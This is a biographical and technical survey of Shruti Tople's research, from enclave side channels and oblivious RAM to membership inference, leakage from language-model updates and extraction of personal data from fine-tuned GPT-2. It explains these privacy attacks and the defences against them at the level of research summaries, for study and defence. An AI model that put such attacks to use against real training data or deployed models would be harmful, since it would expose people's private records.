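# Shruti Tople: from systems security at the National University of Singapore to privacy research at Microsoft

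## Background and doctoral research at the National University of Singapore, 2013–2018

Shruti Tople is a computer security researcher who earned a doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and is now a Principal Researcher at Microsoft. Tople first studied how private data leaks from the computers that process it, and later how it leaks from machine-learning models trained on it.

A hospital that rents a cloud server can encrypt its patient records on disk and in transit, but the processor normally has to decrypt them to compute on them, and whoever controls the operating system can then read them in memory. Chip makers responded with the enclave, or trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that hides a program's code and data from the operating system and the machine's owner. Intel SGX is the main example in Tople's early papers. The operating system can still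 observe much of what the program does, because it allocates memory, fetches files and can time each operation. Security researchers call an indirect signal of this kind a side channel. The most important one here is the access pattern, the sequence of memory or storage locations that a program reads and writes, which a host can watch even when the contents are encrypted. If a medical reference service always fetches the same encrypted block for questions about one disease, a host that learns which block it is can recognise every later question about that disease.

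Data can also leak after training, through the model itself. The attacker then needs access only to the model, not to the machine that trained it. Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. It often works because models fit the records they trained on a little better than other records, so an unusually confident prediction suggests that the record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients of a cancer clinic, revealing that someone's record was in the training data amounts to revealing their diagnosis.

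The standard mathematical limit on this kind of leak is differential privacy. Take a randomised computation M, such as a training procedure, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one record. M is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so the record has little effect. With ε = 1 it is 2.72, and with ε = 5 it is 148.

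The definition limits how well membership inference can work. Let S be the outputs that lead an attacker to declare "this record was in the data". The inequality then caps the attacker's rate of correct detections at e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. Suppose δ is zero and the attacker accepts false alarms on 1% of non-members. At ε = 1, the attacker can catch at most 2.7% of the real members. At ε = 5, the same calculation gives 148%, which is no limit. The companion inequality, with D and D′ swapped, lowers the cap only to 99.3%, so a guarantee with a large ε can hold and still provide very little protection.

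### The doctorate

According to Microsoft Research's undated staff profile, *Shruti Tople*, Tople did a doctorate at the NUS School of Computing and received the Dean's Graduate Research Excellence Award there. Announcing a later round of winners, NUS Computing (2021) described the award as being for senior doctoral students with significant research achievements during their studies. By then it carried S$1,000, and a student could win it only once. The year of Tople's award, the title and year of the thesis, and the supervisor's name are unconfirmed.

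Tople's papers give a better picture of these years than the official record does. The National University of Singapore's curriculum vitae for Prateek Saxena, a computer scientist who joined the university as an assistant professor in 2012, lists eight papers with Tople between 2013 and 2018, none of them from 2014 or 2015. Tople is first author of three. This pattern is typical of a student and supervisor, but co-authorship doesn't prove supervision. Shweta Shinde, then also at NUS, was another frequent co-author, on AUTOCRYPT and Panoply (both described below) and later on Privado, a 2018 system for running neural networks in enclaves. Tople is not an author of M2R (2015) or *Preventing Page Faults from Telling your Secrets* (2016), two papers from Saxena's group that deal with closely related leaks and are easy to misattribute.

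### From encrypted web pages to enclaves

Attackers regularly break into web servers, and an attacker who controls a server can read whatever the server reads. In *AUTOCRYPT*, Tople, Shinde and colleagues (2013) investigated a design in which the server receives sensitive web content only in encrypted form. The server runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares physical hardware with others.

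The server still has to process the encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption partly solves this problem by allowing some computations on encrypted values. Under a scheme that supports addition, a server can combine the encryption of 20 with the encryption of 22 to get an encryption of 42, without decrypting any of the three numbers. A different scheme might let the server test whether two encrypted words match. But each practical scheme supports only a narrow set of operations, so a program that adds two numbers and then compares the result with a third can't run as written.

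AUTOCRYPT therefore sacrifices generality, and also speed, because arithmetic on encrypted numbers is much slower than ordinary arithmetic. Tople and her colleagues designed it to defend against intruders who arrive over the network. They assumed that the cloud underneath the virtual machine is honest, so AUTOCRYPT offers no protection against a dishonest cloud operator. A companion paper at the same conference, CRYPTONS, described how to protect sensitive content from weaknesses in the user's own software. Tople was the fourth of its six authors.

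Four years later the group had reversed that trust assumption. *Panoply* (Shinde, Le Tien and colleagues, 2017), on which Tople was third of four authors, treated the cloud's own software as hostile and trusted the processor instead. This shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the code that has to behave correctly for the data to stay safe. On a conventional machine, that base includes the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines), the operating system and the web server, which together exceed ten million lines of code, according to slides Shinde and colleagues presented. The processor's SGX feature cuts the base to the application itself, because nothing outside the enclave can read or alter what is inside.

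Code in an SGX enclave cannot directly make system calls, the requests that applications constantly make to the operating system, for example to open a file or send a message. One solution is to run a library operating system inside the enclave. It reproduces much of what an operating system does, so existing programs run without changes. Panoply uses thin wrappers instead. When the application calls a function in the standard C library, the wrapper passes the call to the ordinary library outside the enclave and brings back the result, which keeps the C library out of the trusted code.

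Each of these calls has to cross the enclave's boundary, which takes time. The results also come from an untrusted operating system, so the code inside the enclave has to check them. For example, it has to detect the error if the system reports that it read 5,000 bytes into a space that holds 4,000.

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether the smaller trusted base justifies this. Shinde and colleagues argued that a library operating system, with its C library, makes the trusted code two orders of magnitude larger than a thin wrapper does. *Graphene-SGX*, the paper on a rival system of that type, calls the worries about size and speed "greatly exaggerated". It notes that the Panoply paper found Graphene-SGX to be 5–10% faster, but concedes that the arguments about size are "more nuanced". The case for Panoply is therefore that it has less trusted code in which errors could occur,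 and a user who cares mainly about speed has little reason to choose it.

Neither approach hides the access pattern. An application in a Panoply enclave must still request each file it opens from the operating system by name. Tople's next two first-author papers on the subject addressed this problem.

### What a program's behaviour gives away

Access patterns can reveal sensitive information. Stefanov et al. (2018) cite a 2012 demonstration by Islam and others in which an observer watched accesses to an encrypted email archive and inferred up to 80% of the users' search queries without decrypting anything. Tople had already worked on a version of this problem as third author of OblivP2P (2016), a peer-to-peer system for sharing content that hides who requests what.

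A program can leak secrets through the steps it runs as well as through storage. For example, a program might check a secret eight-byte password one byte at a time and stop at the first mismatch. A host that can submit guesses and count the program's steps learns how many leading bytes were right, even if the password is encrypted. It then needs at most 256 guesses for each byte, or 2,048 in all, whereas blind guessing could take 256^8, or about 18 billion billion.

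The remedy is input-oblivious execution, which means rewriting a program so that its visible behaviour is the same whatever the secret input. In *On the Trade-Offs in Oblivious Execution Techniques* (2017), Tople and Saxena examined the trade-offs of doing this to real software. They first showed that the danger is practical by describing a "logic-reuse attack", which recovers every byte of an encrypted input when a program lacks oblivious protection. They then took 30 common Linux utilities, the small programs that sort, search and count text, and transformed them by hand using known techniques.

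| Cost of making the program oblivious | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| No change needed | 6 |
| Constant factor, O(1) | 11 |
| Grows in proportion to the input, O(N) | 11 |
| Grows exponentially, O(2^N) | 2 |

The spread arises because the techniques add different amounts of work to different programs. A program that treats every byte alike, such as one that adds up all the bytes in a file, is already oblivious. If a program branches on a secret, the rewritten version executes both branches and keeps the result it needs, which may take little more than twice the work. If a program looks up one entry in a table, the rewritten version has to touch every entry, so the work grows with the size of the table.

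Loops are the difficult case. If a secret number determines how many times a loop runs, hiding that number means always running the loop the maximum number of times. For a 32-bit secret, that is more than four billion rounds, even if the secret number is three. Theorists knew about this limit before 2017. Tople and Saxena provided evidence that it occurs in two real applications, but they also found that 17 of the 30 utilities either needed no change or slowed down only by a constant factor. Thirty hand-picked text tools are a small and rather tidy sample, though, and the proportions could be quite different for a database or a browser.

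### PRO-ORAM

For programs that look things up in large stores of data, Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a better option than touching every item. Goldreich and Ostrovsky developed it between 1987 and 1996. ORAM reads and rearranges stored data so that the access pattern reveals nothing about which item was wanted, but it has always been slow. In *PRO-ORAM*, Tople, Jia and Saxena (2019) observed that the best known schemes need time that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. They set out to make the delay constant for one large class of uses, in which data is written once and then only read, as in a photo archive or a film library. A preprint appeared in 2018, and by publication Tople's affiliation was Microsoft.

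Hiding which encrypted blocks are being read from the host that stores them is difficult, though it is easier when the data is read-only. Suppose an archive has 10,000 encrypted blocks. The simplest safe method reads all 10,000 for every request, so the host learns nothing. Shuffling the blocks into a secret order takes less work, and each request then appears to go to a random place. This fails when someone requests the same block twice, because the host sees the repeat.

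The classical repair combines the shuffle with a small cache and a fresh shuffle at intervals. In simplified form, with an enclave doing the work and a reshuffle every 100 requests, it goes like this:

1. The enclave starts with the blocks in a secret random order and an empty cache with room for 100 of them.
2. When a request arrives, the enclave reads through the whole cache, so that the host can't tell whether the wanted block was there.
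3. If the block is missing from the cache, the enclave fetches it from its shuffled place. If the block is present, the enclave fetches some other block at random from the places it has not yet visited. Either way the host sees one fetch from one fresh place, and the fetched block joins the cache.
4. After 100 requests the cache is full. The enclave switches to a new secret order and starts again.

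The saving is large. The figures below are the total number of blocks read or written over 100 requests, assuming an ideal shuffle that reads and writes each block once.

| Blocks touched over 100 requests | Full scan | Reshuffle every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching from storage | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Reading through the cache | 0 | 10,000 |
| Shuffling | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 30,100 |
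| Average per request | 10,000 | 301 |

Real shuffles take more work than this because the host observes the shuffle too and the enclave can't hold all the data at once. If the shuffle took four passes, the total would rise to 90,100, still one-eleventh of the total for scanning.

The interval of 100 was chosen to keep the average number of block accesses per request low. With N blocks and a reshuffle every k requests, that average is 1 + k + 2N/k. For 10,000 blocks, reshuffling every 10 requests gives an average of 2,011, mostly from shuffling, while reshuffling every 1,000 gives 1,021, mostly from reading the cache. The average is lowest when k is about 141, and the best k grows with the square root of N.

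However, the delay is not spread evenly across requests. Ninety-nine requests go through quickly, and then all users wait while the enclave moves 20,000 blocks. With blocks of 256 KB, the size for which Tople and colleagues report their latencies, the archive holds about 2.6 GB and the shuffle moves twice that. Users would not accept a photo archive that froze for this long after every hundredth picture.

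The system can avoid this wait when the data is read-only. Because reads don't change the data, it can keep two copies and answer requests from one while the enclave shuffles the other for the next round. At the end of the round, the enclave swaps the copies and discards the cache, because the fresh copy already contains the same blocks. If users could also write, the enclave would have to transfer each changed block to the new copy without revealing which blocks had changed, and it could not finish the shuffle until the last write had arrived.

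Shuffling also splits well across many processor cores. In the example, the enclave has to move 200 blocks in the background for each request it answers, so 20 parallel workers would need to move only 10 each. Tople and colleagues credit their constant delay to this kind of heavy parallelism in both the ORAM construction and the shuffle. They also use SGX to reduce communication, because a trusted enclave beside the data can do the shuffling there and send only the requested block over the network.

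Their measurements support the design, at least at the scale they tried. On gigabyte-sized datasets, the computation for each access to a 256 KB block took less than a second. Throughput ranged from tens to hundreds of megabytes per second (at least about forty blocks per second), which exceeded the network bandwidth available to average users at the time. In the experiments, sending the final block over the network appeared to add more delay than the protocol's computation.

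"Constant latency" means that the user's wait stays constant, although the total work per request grows with the number of blocks. In the simplified scheme, each request requires 2N/k block moves of background shuffling, or 2√N when k = √N. That is 200 moves for 10,000 blocks and 2,000 for a million, so keeping the wait the same requires ten times as many workers.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a catch. In *Is there an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound for Online Reads?*, Weiss and Wichs (2018) note that Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved a logarithmic minimum overhead for any scheme that only moves blocks without manipulating them in other ways, and that this bound also covers read-only ORAM. Restricting users to reading therefore doesn't eliminate the work in such schemes, but it lets the system do it while nobody is waiting, which is most of what matters for a photo archive.

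The design also relies heavily on the enclave, which sees every request unencrypted. ORAM researchers have since looked for ways to avoid trusting an intermediary. In *MVP-ORAM*, Vassantlal, Heydari and colleagues (2026) avoid trusted proxies because these require extra security assumptions. They describe existing protocols as still limited when many clients connect at once or some machines do not follow the protocol.

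### A first paper on machine learning

Most of Tople's other papers from these years were on systems security or closely related topics. VeriCount (2018), with Tople as first author, used hardware and software isolation so that a provider's count of a customer's resource use could be verified. In a 2017 paper, Tople, Amrit Kumar, Clément Fischer and Saxena examined how far outsiders can trace payments in the cryptocurrency Monero.

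Auror (2016), by Shiqi Shen, Tople and Saxena, is the earliest paper on machine learning in Microsoft Research's list of Tople's publications. It proposes a defence against poisoning in collaborative deep learning, where several parties train one model together. Each party keeps its own data and sends in only the model updates computed from it. Because nobody else can inspect that data, a dishonest participant can train on deliberately mislabelled examples and introduce errors into the shared model. Tople's research on what private data a model might leak came later.

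## The move to Microsoft and the first studies of what trained models reveal, 2018–2021

Tople was publishing from Microsoft Research by October 2018, when the first preprint of Privado appeared with that affiliation but no named laboratory. Microsoft lists the paper among its India lab's publications, so Tople may have started there. By October 2021 the affiliation on Tople's papers was Microsoft Research, Cambridge. Microsoft Research's announcement of a summit talk, *Research talk* (2021), introduced Tople as a senior researcher in the Confidential Computing team there. Neither the joining date nor any earlier internship at the company is confirmed.

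Tople's colleagues in that group included Olga Ohrimenko, who had joined it in 2014, according to an undated RSA Conference speaker profile, *Olya Ohrimenko*. Ohrimenko had moved to the University of Melbourne by 2020 but co-wrote two of the papers below.

### Privado

In *Privado* (2018), Tople, Karan Grover, Shweta Shinde, Ranjita Bhagwan and Ramachandran Ramjee applied the earlier access-pattern work to neural networks. If a hospital sends an encrypted scan to a neural network in an SGX enclave, the server's operator can still see which memory addresses the network accesses.

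Those addresses depend on the scan because of a step called ReLU, which many networks apply after each layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Common software libraries implemented it with an "if" statement, so the program accessed different addresses for positive and negative numbers. The operator could therefore record a one or a zero for each number. In a network's last layers, pictures of the same kind of object tend to produce similar patterns of ones and zeros.

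To exploit this, the attacker signs up as an ordinary customer, submits images and records the memory trace and the answer for each. A simple classifier then learns to match traces to answers. With 10,000 images, it identified the category of encrypted inputs with 97% accuracy for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 71% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The networks under attack were only slightly more accurate, at 99% and 79%. These results are a worst case because they assume that the operator sees every memory address. The attack recovers only the category, not the picture, but the category of a medical scan may be the diagnosis.

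In Tople's 2017 study with Saxena, loops whose length depends on a secret had the highest overhead. Neural networks don't have such loops, because the length of their loops depends on the size of the network, which is public. More than 90% of the computation in many networks is matrix multiplication, which takes the same steps whatever the input. In the remaining branches, the program either writes a value or does nothing. Privado automatically finds these branches and replaces them with an instruction that compares two values inside the processor and keeps the right one, so the operator sees the same addresses in both cases.

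The first preprint reported an average slowdown of 20.77% across ten networks. A later version added an eleventh, which brought the average down to 17.18%. Results ranged from 27.4% faster than the unprotected network to 90.4% slower, so the average isn't very informative. Most of the slowdown came from the enclave's limited memory, about 90 MB on the test machine, which forced larger networks to keep swapping data in and out. Hiding the access pattern added only about 1%. The researchers conceded that their automatic analysis could miss a branch, but they found no differences when they compared traces for all the inputs in their datasets.

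### Causal learning as a privacy defence

Privado protects a customer's query while the network processes it, but it does not prevent membership inference. In *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019), Tople and her Microsoft Research colleagues Amit Sharma and Aditya Nori proposed reducing this risk by changing which features a model uses. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020.

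An associational model uses every available feature, whereas a causal model uses only the direct causes of the outcome. Suppose a hospital predicts lung disease from patients' smoking history and the clinic they attended. If one clinic treats many smokers, knowing the clinic helps with predictions at this hospital but would mislead at another. The associational model uses both features, while the causal model uses only smoking history.

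The causal model has fewer features to fit, and the relation it learns should hold for everyone, so one unusual patient has less room to distort it. The formal version of this argument relies on sensitivity, the largest change in a model's learned parameters that replacing one training record can cause. A standard way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to the parameters. With sensitivity Δ and noise of scale b, the privacy parameter is

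ε = Δ / b.

Tople and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the sensitivity of causal learning is no higher than that of associational learning. The same noise therefore gives a causal model an equal or smaller ε. In an invented example, one record can shift the associational model by up to 2 and the causal model by up to 1, so noise of scale 1 gives ε = 2 and ε = 1, respectively. For an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms, correct detections are then capped at 7.4% for the associational model and 2.7% for the causal one. But the two sensitivities can also be equal, so the theorem guarantees only that the causal model's protection is no worse.

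The assumptions are demanding. The modeller must know which features are causes and have measured all of them, and the relation between causes and outcome must stay the same wherever the model is used. The proof about sensitivity also requires plenty of data and a strongly convex loss, which means the model's error, plotted against its parameters, forms a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep neural networks generally don't have such a loss, so for them the experiments matter more than the proof.

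The first experiments used data from four Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how the probability of each variable depends on its causes, so the true causes were known. The researchers compared a causal model with a neural network that used all the variables. They gave the attacker equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%.

When the non-members came from the same distribution as the training data, the causal model's advantage disappeared with enough data. On the Child dataset, where the task was to predict an X-ray report, attacks on the neural network were over 60% accurate for small training sets but only 50% accurate after 10,000 records. The differences were large when the researchers randomly altered the distribution of the non-members' features. Attack accuracy reached 80% against the neural network, but stayed below 60% against the causal model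 and fell to 50% with more than 100,000 records.

They also tested what happens when the modeller gets the causes wrong, using the Sachs dataset on proteins in cells.

| Features in the model | Attack accuracy | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The two true causes | 50% | 79% |
| The two causes and one other feature | 52% | 75% |
| The two causes and two other features | 61% | 68.8% |
| All features (neural network) | 76% | 73% |

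One mistake therefore did little harm here, while a second made the attack noticeably better.

The last experiment used coloured digits. In the training images, low digits were mostly red and high digits mostly green, and in the test images the researchers reversed this pattern 90% of the time. Colour was therefore a misleading feature, while shape was the causal one. The researchers had no causal diagram for images, so they used invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that looks for features that work equally well in several settings. The IRM model scored 70% in training and 69% in testing, and attack accuracy against it was 53%. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 87% in training but only 16% in testing, and attack accuracy against it was 66%.

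These experiments partly measure how well an attacker can tell two distributions apart, rather than what a model reveals about individual records, because members and non-members in the shifted tests came from different distributions. For example, an attacker who knows the correct labels of the coloured digits could call an image a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. Against the ordinary model, this would be right for 87% of members and 84% of non-members, or 85.5% overall, even if the model had memorised no individual images. Against the IRM model, it would be right 50.5% of the time. Attacks on the neural network in the Child experiment also became more accurate as the training set grew, which fits this explanation because memorisation usually becomes less of a problem with more data. The experiments are therefore better evidence that causal models behave consistently across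 settings than that they conceal which records they were trained on.

### Later tests of the causal claim

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) soon tested the idea under more realistic conditions in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*. They considered it unrealistic for most applications to assume that the modeller knows all the true causal features beforehand, so they asked whether any model that performs well on a new kind of data also leaks less.

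A model that is more accurate on unfamiliar data doesn't always leak less about its training data. The researchers trained classifiers on pictures of digits and clothing rotated by 15 to 75 degrees, then tested them at 0 and 90 degrees. One training method, Random-Match, was more accurate than IRM at the new angles but more vulnerable to membership inference. Leakage depended more consistently on how well a model had learned stable features than on its accuracy at the new angles. Stable features, such as an object's shape, are those whose relation to the answer stays the same across settings. The researchers measured how well a model had learned them by checking whether it represented rotated copies of the same object in similar ways.

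Perfect-Match was the most accurate method and leaked the least. With differentially private training, it was also more accurate than ordinary training at the same ε. But it requires knowing which training images show the same object, and few real datasets include that information. On chest X-rays from three sources, Mahajan and colleagues could not measure stable features and drew no conclusion about whether such features protect privacy.

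In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) also used causal reasoning, but to work out why membership inference succeeds. Tople was fourth of the five authors and Saxena last. In one example, attacks were 47 percentage points more accurate on networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy than on networks with almost none. But a network's size affects both the gap and the attack, and once the researchers adjusted for size, the effect of the gap fell to 30 points. Across six attacks, they tested 18 versions of earlier explanations and refuted seven. They also found that different attacks depend on different causes, and that defences which discourage overfitting reduce some of these causes without eliminating them.

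Baluta and colleagues did not test causal models as a defence, so their results don't contradict the 2019 theorem. They do weaken the general argument that a model which generalises better must be more private. The remaining claim is narrower, that models relying on stable features leaked less in controlled tests. Good accuracy on new data doesn't prove that a model relies on such features, and these papers offer no dependable way to build a model that does from ordinary data.

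### Comparing a language model before and after an update

Companies regularly retrain language models on new text. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues investigated what an attacker can learn by querying the old and new versions side by side. Tople was third of eight authors. The paper is Tople's earliest listed work with Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and Boris Köpf, who both worked with Tople again.

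An attacker might get both versions in several ways. A phone may still have last month's keyboard model when the new one arrives. If a company adapts a public model to its own emails, anyone who can use the adapted model can also download the original. If a company retrains a model because someone asked it to delete their messages, comparing the old and new versions can expose those messages.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The differential score (DS) of a phrase adds up how much the probability of each token rose between the old model M and the new model M′:

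DS(t₁…tₙ) = Σᵢ [M′(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁)].

Suppose the new training data includes emails about a merger. With invented probabilities, the phrase "merger talks resumed" might score as follows.

| Token | Old model | New model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| merger | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| talks | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| resumed | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Differential score | | | 1.052 |

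The everyday phrase "thank you all" has probabilities of 0.02, 0.80 and 0.30 in the old model and 0.02, 0.81 and 0.30 in the new one, so its differential score is only 0.01. Yet it is almost five times as likely as the merger phrase in the new model (0.0049 against 0.0010, multiplying the three probabilities). An attacker with only the new model would therefore find "thank you all" before the merger phrase, but having both models would reverse the order.

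The researchers used beam search to look for the phrase, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it. Beam search builds phrases one token at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring beginnings at each step. Checking every phrase would take too long, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ five-token phrases.

They first tested this by planting artificial phrases, called canaries, in the training data and trying to recover them. In most of the combinations they tried, the search ranked the canary above every other phrase it found. The search succeeded in some of them even when canaries made up only about one token in a million. Phrases made of rare words were the most exposed. In a recurrent neural network trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, one such canary scored 2.83 out of a possible 5 at that frequency. "NASA used deadly carbon devices", which mixes common and rare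 words, scored just 0.23, but 3.04 when it was ten times as frequent.

The researchers then added real messages from online newsgroups. After an update with messages about ice hockey, the search found phrases such as "Minnesota North Stars playoff" without any hint about the topic. For a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics, a search starting with the single word "Turkey" returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as the second result, although the phrase appeared only six times. The same search on the new model alone did not return it in the top 10,000 results.

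Other phrases were harder to recover. The attacker had to supply the first four words of "Israel allows freedom of religion" before the full phrase ranked first. Some high-scoring phrases, including "Saudi troops surrounded village", never appeared in the messages. The attack was therefore good at revealing what the new text was about, but an attacker couldn't be sure that a particular phrase appeared in it. These results also come from small models of the time, either recurrent networks with one or two layers or a four-layer transformer, an early and much smaller version of the models behind today's chatbots.

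Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested several ways to reduce the leak. Retraining from scratch on the private text mixed with a large amount of public text barely helped, and the NASA canary still scored 3.04. Training the existing model further on the same mixture made the leak slightly worse, at 3.27. But a second round of training on public text alone reduced the score to 0.26, as long as the attacker never saw the intermediate model.

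Differential privacy stopped the attack but made the models much less accurate. On the smallest dataset, a canary's score fell from 3.94 to 0.00045 at ε = 5 and to 0.0021 at ε = 111, while accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 11.89% and 13.34%, respectively. The models trained with differential privacy were essentially predicting only the most common words, so it is unsurprising that they didn't reproduce a canary.

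A less demanding option is to show users only the few most likely next words. This made the extracted sentences less characteristic of the private text without making the model less useful. It works only if the company controls access to the model, for example through an online service. For models on people's phones, the researchers suggested using an enclave to enforce the limit.

### Related attacks and the 2021 summit

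Tople also returned to collaborative training, the setting of the 2016 Auror paper. *FALCON* (2020) describes how three parties can securely train and run a neural network on private data, even if one of them cheats. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) shows that a participant can still query the finished model to infer the make-up of another's data, such as the proportion of women among a rival bank's customers, even if the training data left out gender. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a company adds a private final layer to an unchanged public language model, an attacker can closely copy the combined model with a small number of ordinary-looking queries.

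Tople spoke about the tension between privacy and usefulness at the 2021 Microsoft Research Summit. Microsoft Research called balancing the two a key challenge and said the talk would show how causal learning can play "an important role" in improving privacy. This description is more optimistic than the paper with Mahajan from the same year, but the wording is Microsoft's and may not reflect Tople's emphasis.

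Tople also led a discussion there with Ohrimenko, Divya Gupta of Microsoft Research and Reza Shokri of NUS, the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced membership inference attacks on neural networks. According to the announcement, Microsoft Research's *Panel* (2021), one topic was how to close the gap between theoretical and practical privacy attacks. The study of model updates contains an example of that gap. Training with ε = 111 defeated the attack the researchers tried, even though e^ε is then about 10⁴⁸, which in theory gives no protection.

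## Measuring what language models leak about their training data, 2022–2025

Before researchers could close the gap between theoretical and practical attacks, they had to agree on what they were measuring, and in 2022 they did not. Even for membership inference, published definitions differed in ways that could substantially change the results. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) collected these definitions and rewrote them in a common form. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of paper that organises existing research.) Tople was seventh of the eight authors. Two of the others, Ahmed Salem and Andrew Paverd, were Microsoft colleagues who worked with Tople repeatedly in these years. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023.

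### Privacy games

The common form comes from cryptography. A privacy game is a random experiment in which a challenger trains a model and an adversary tries to guess a secret about the training data. The basic membership game goes like this:

1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population. These are the training set.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a new record from the population.
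4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
5. The adversary receives the model and the chosen record, and guesses how the coin landed. The adversary also knows the population, the training method and n.

Blind guessing is right half the time, so the researchers measure success by the adversary's advantage, 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1. An adversary who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

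The game measures average risk when the record is chosen at random, but worst-case risk when the adversary chooses it. The adversary can pick an outlier, which the model is unlikely to handle well unless that record was in its training data. A hospital's model could therefore show a low average risk and still expose a few unusual patients.

Other changes introduce errors. Some researchers altered step 3 so that tails never produces a record that is also in the training set, which lets the adversary do better than chance without looking at the model. Suppose half of all the emails in a company's archive are the same automatic reply. Any sizeable training set will almost certainly contain that reply, so under the altered rule it never comes up on tails. An adversary who guesses heads for the automatic reply and tails for everything else is right about 75% of the time, an advantage of 0.5. Under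 the original rule, the same strategy is right only half the time.

Salem and colleagues then compared five kinds of attack. Besides membership inference, these were:

- attribute inference, which fills in a missing detail of a record
- reconstruction, which recovers a whole record
- property inference, which learns a statistic about the training data, such as the proportion of women
- distinguishing, in which the adversary chooses two datasets that differ in one record and works out which of them the challenger used (this is the attack that differential privacy directly limits).

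For every pair, they established whether security against one attack implies security against the other.

| Security against this attack... | Membership | Attribute | Reconstruction | Distinguishing | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing | Yes | Yes | Yes, under some conditions | – | No |
| Membership | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attribute | Yes, but weaker | – | No | No | No |
| Reconstruction | Yes, but much weaker | Yes, but much weaker | – | No | No |
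| Property | No | No | No | No | – |

Some of the "yes" entries have little practical value. If an attribute has ten possible values, limiting the advantage of attribute inference to 0.05 only limits the advantage of membership inference to 0.5. For reconstruction, the limit grows with the number of possible records, and text has so many that the limit is useless.

Security against membership inference doesn't rule out reconstruction, even though reconstruction looks like the harder attack. This is because the adversary in the reconstruction game knows every training record except one. When the researchers gave the membership adversary the same knowledge, security against membership inference did rule out reconstruction.

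Differential privacy gives no general protection against property inference, so it can't be relied on to stop the attack in Tople's 2020 paper with Zhang and Ohrimenko, in which one participant learns the make-up of another's data. The researchers also analysed a version of membership inference in which members and non-members can come from different populations, and proved that the adversary's advantage in this version is at most the sum of an advantage from membership inference and one from property inference. The attack scores in the shifted tests of Tople's 2019 paper on causal learning may also combine membership and property inference.

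### Names and addresses in fine-tuned models

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023), on which Tople was fourth of six authors, measured the risk that a model will reveal personally identifiable information (PII) from its training data. PII is text that identifies a person, such as a name, address or telephone number. A company that trains a model on its emails may care more about whether the model will reveal a customer's address than about whether a particular email was in the data.

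Nils Lukas, then at the University of Waterloo, did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. Tople's staff profile lists him as one of six past interns, along with Bijeeta Pal from Cornell, Varun Chandrasekaran from Wisconsin–Madison, Ana-Maria Cretu from Imperial College London, Jiayuan Ye from NUS and Xiaoyang Wang from Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

The researchers distinguished three attacks by what the attacker already knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training text, so they generate a large amount of text from the model and collect the PII in it. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence from the training data with the PII blanked out, such as "On May 23rd, [MASK] was admitted to the hospital", and tries to fill in the blank. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

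For reconstruction and inference, the attack tries different names in the gap and keeps the one that makes the whole sentence most probable according to the model. An earlier attack used only the words before the gap. On one model, also using the words after it raised the share of names recovered from court cases from 5.81% to 18.27%.

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, in sizes from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. For training data, they used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of healthcare facilities. To avoid counting names from GPT-2's original training data, they excluded any personally identifiable information (PII) they could extract from the public model.

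They tested two defences. The first, scrubbing, uses software called a tagger to find PII in the training text and replace it with a blank. The second is differentially private training with ε = 8. The results below are for the 774-million-parameter model and the court cases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

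| | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training PII extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of generated PII that was real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference accuracy, 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference AUC | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

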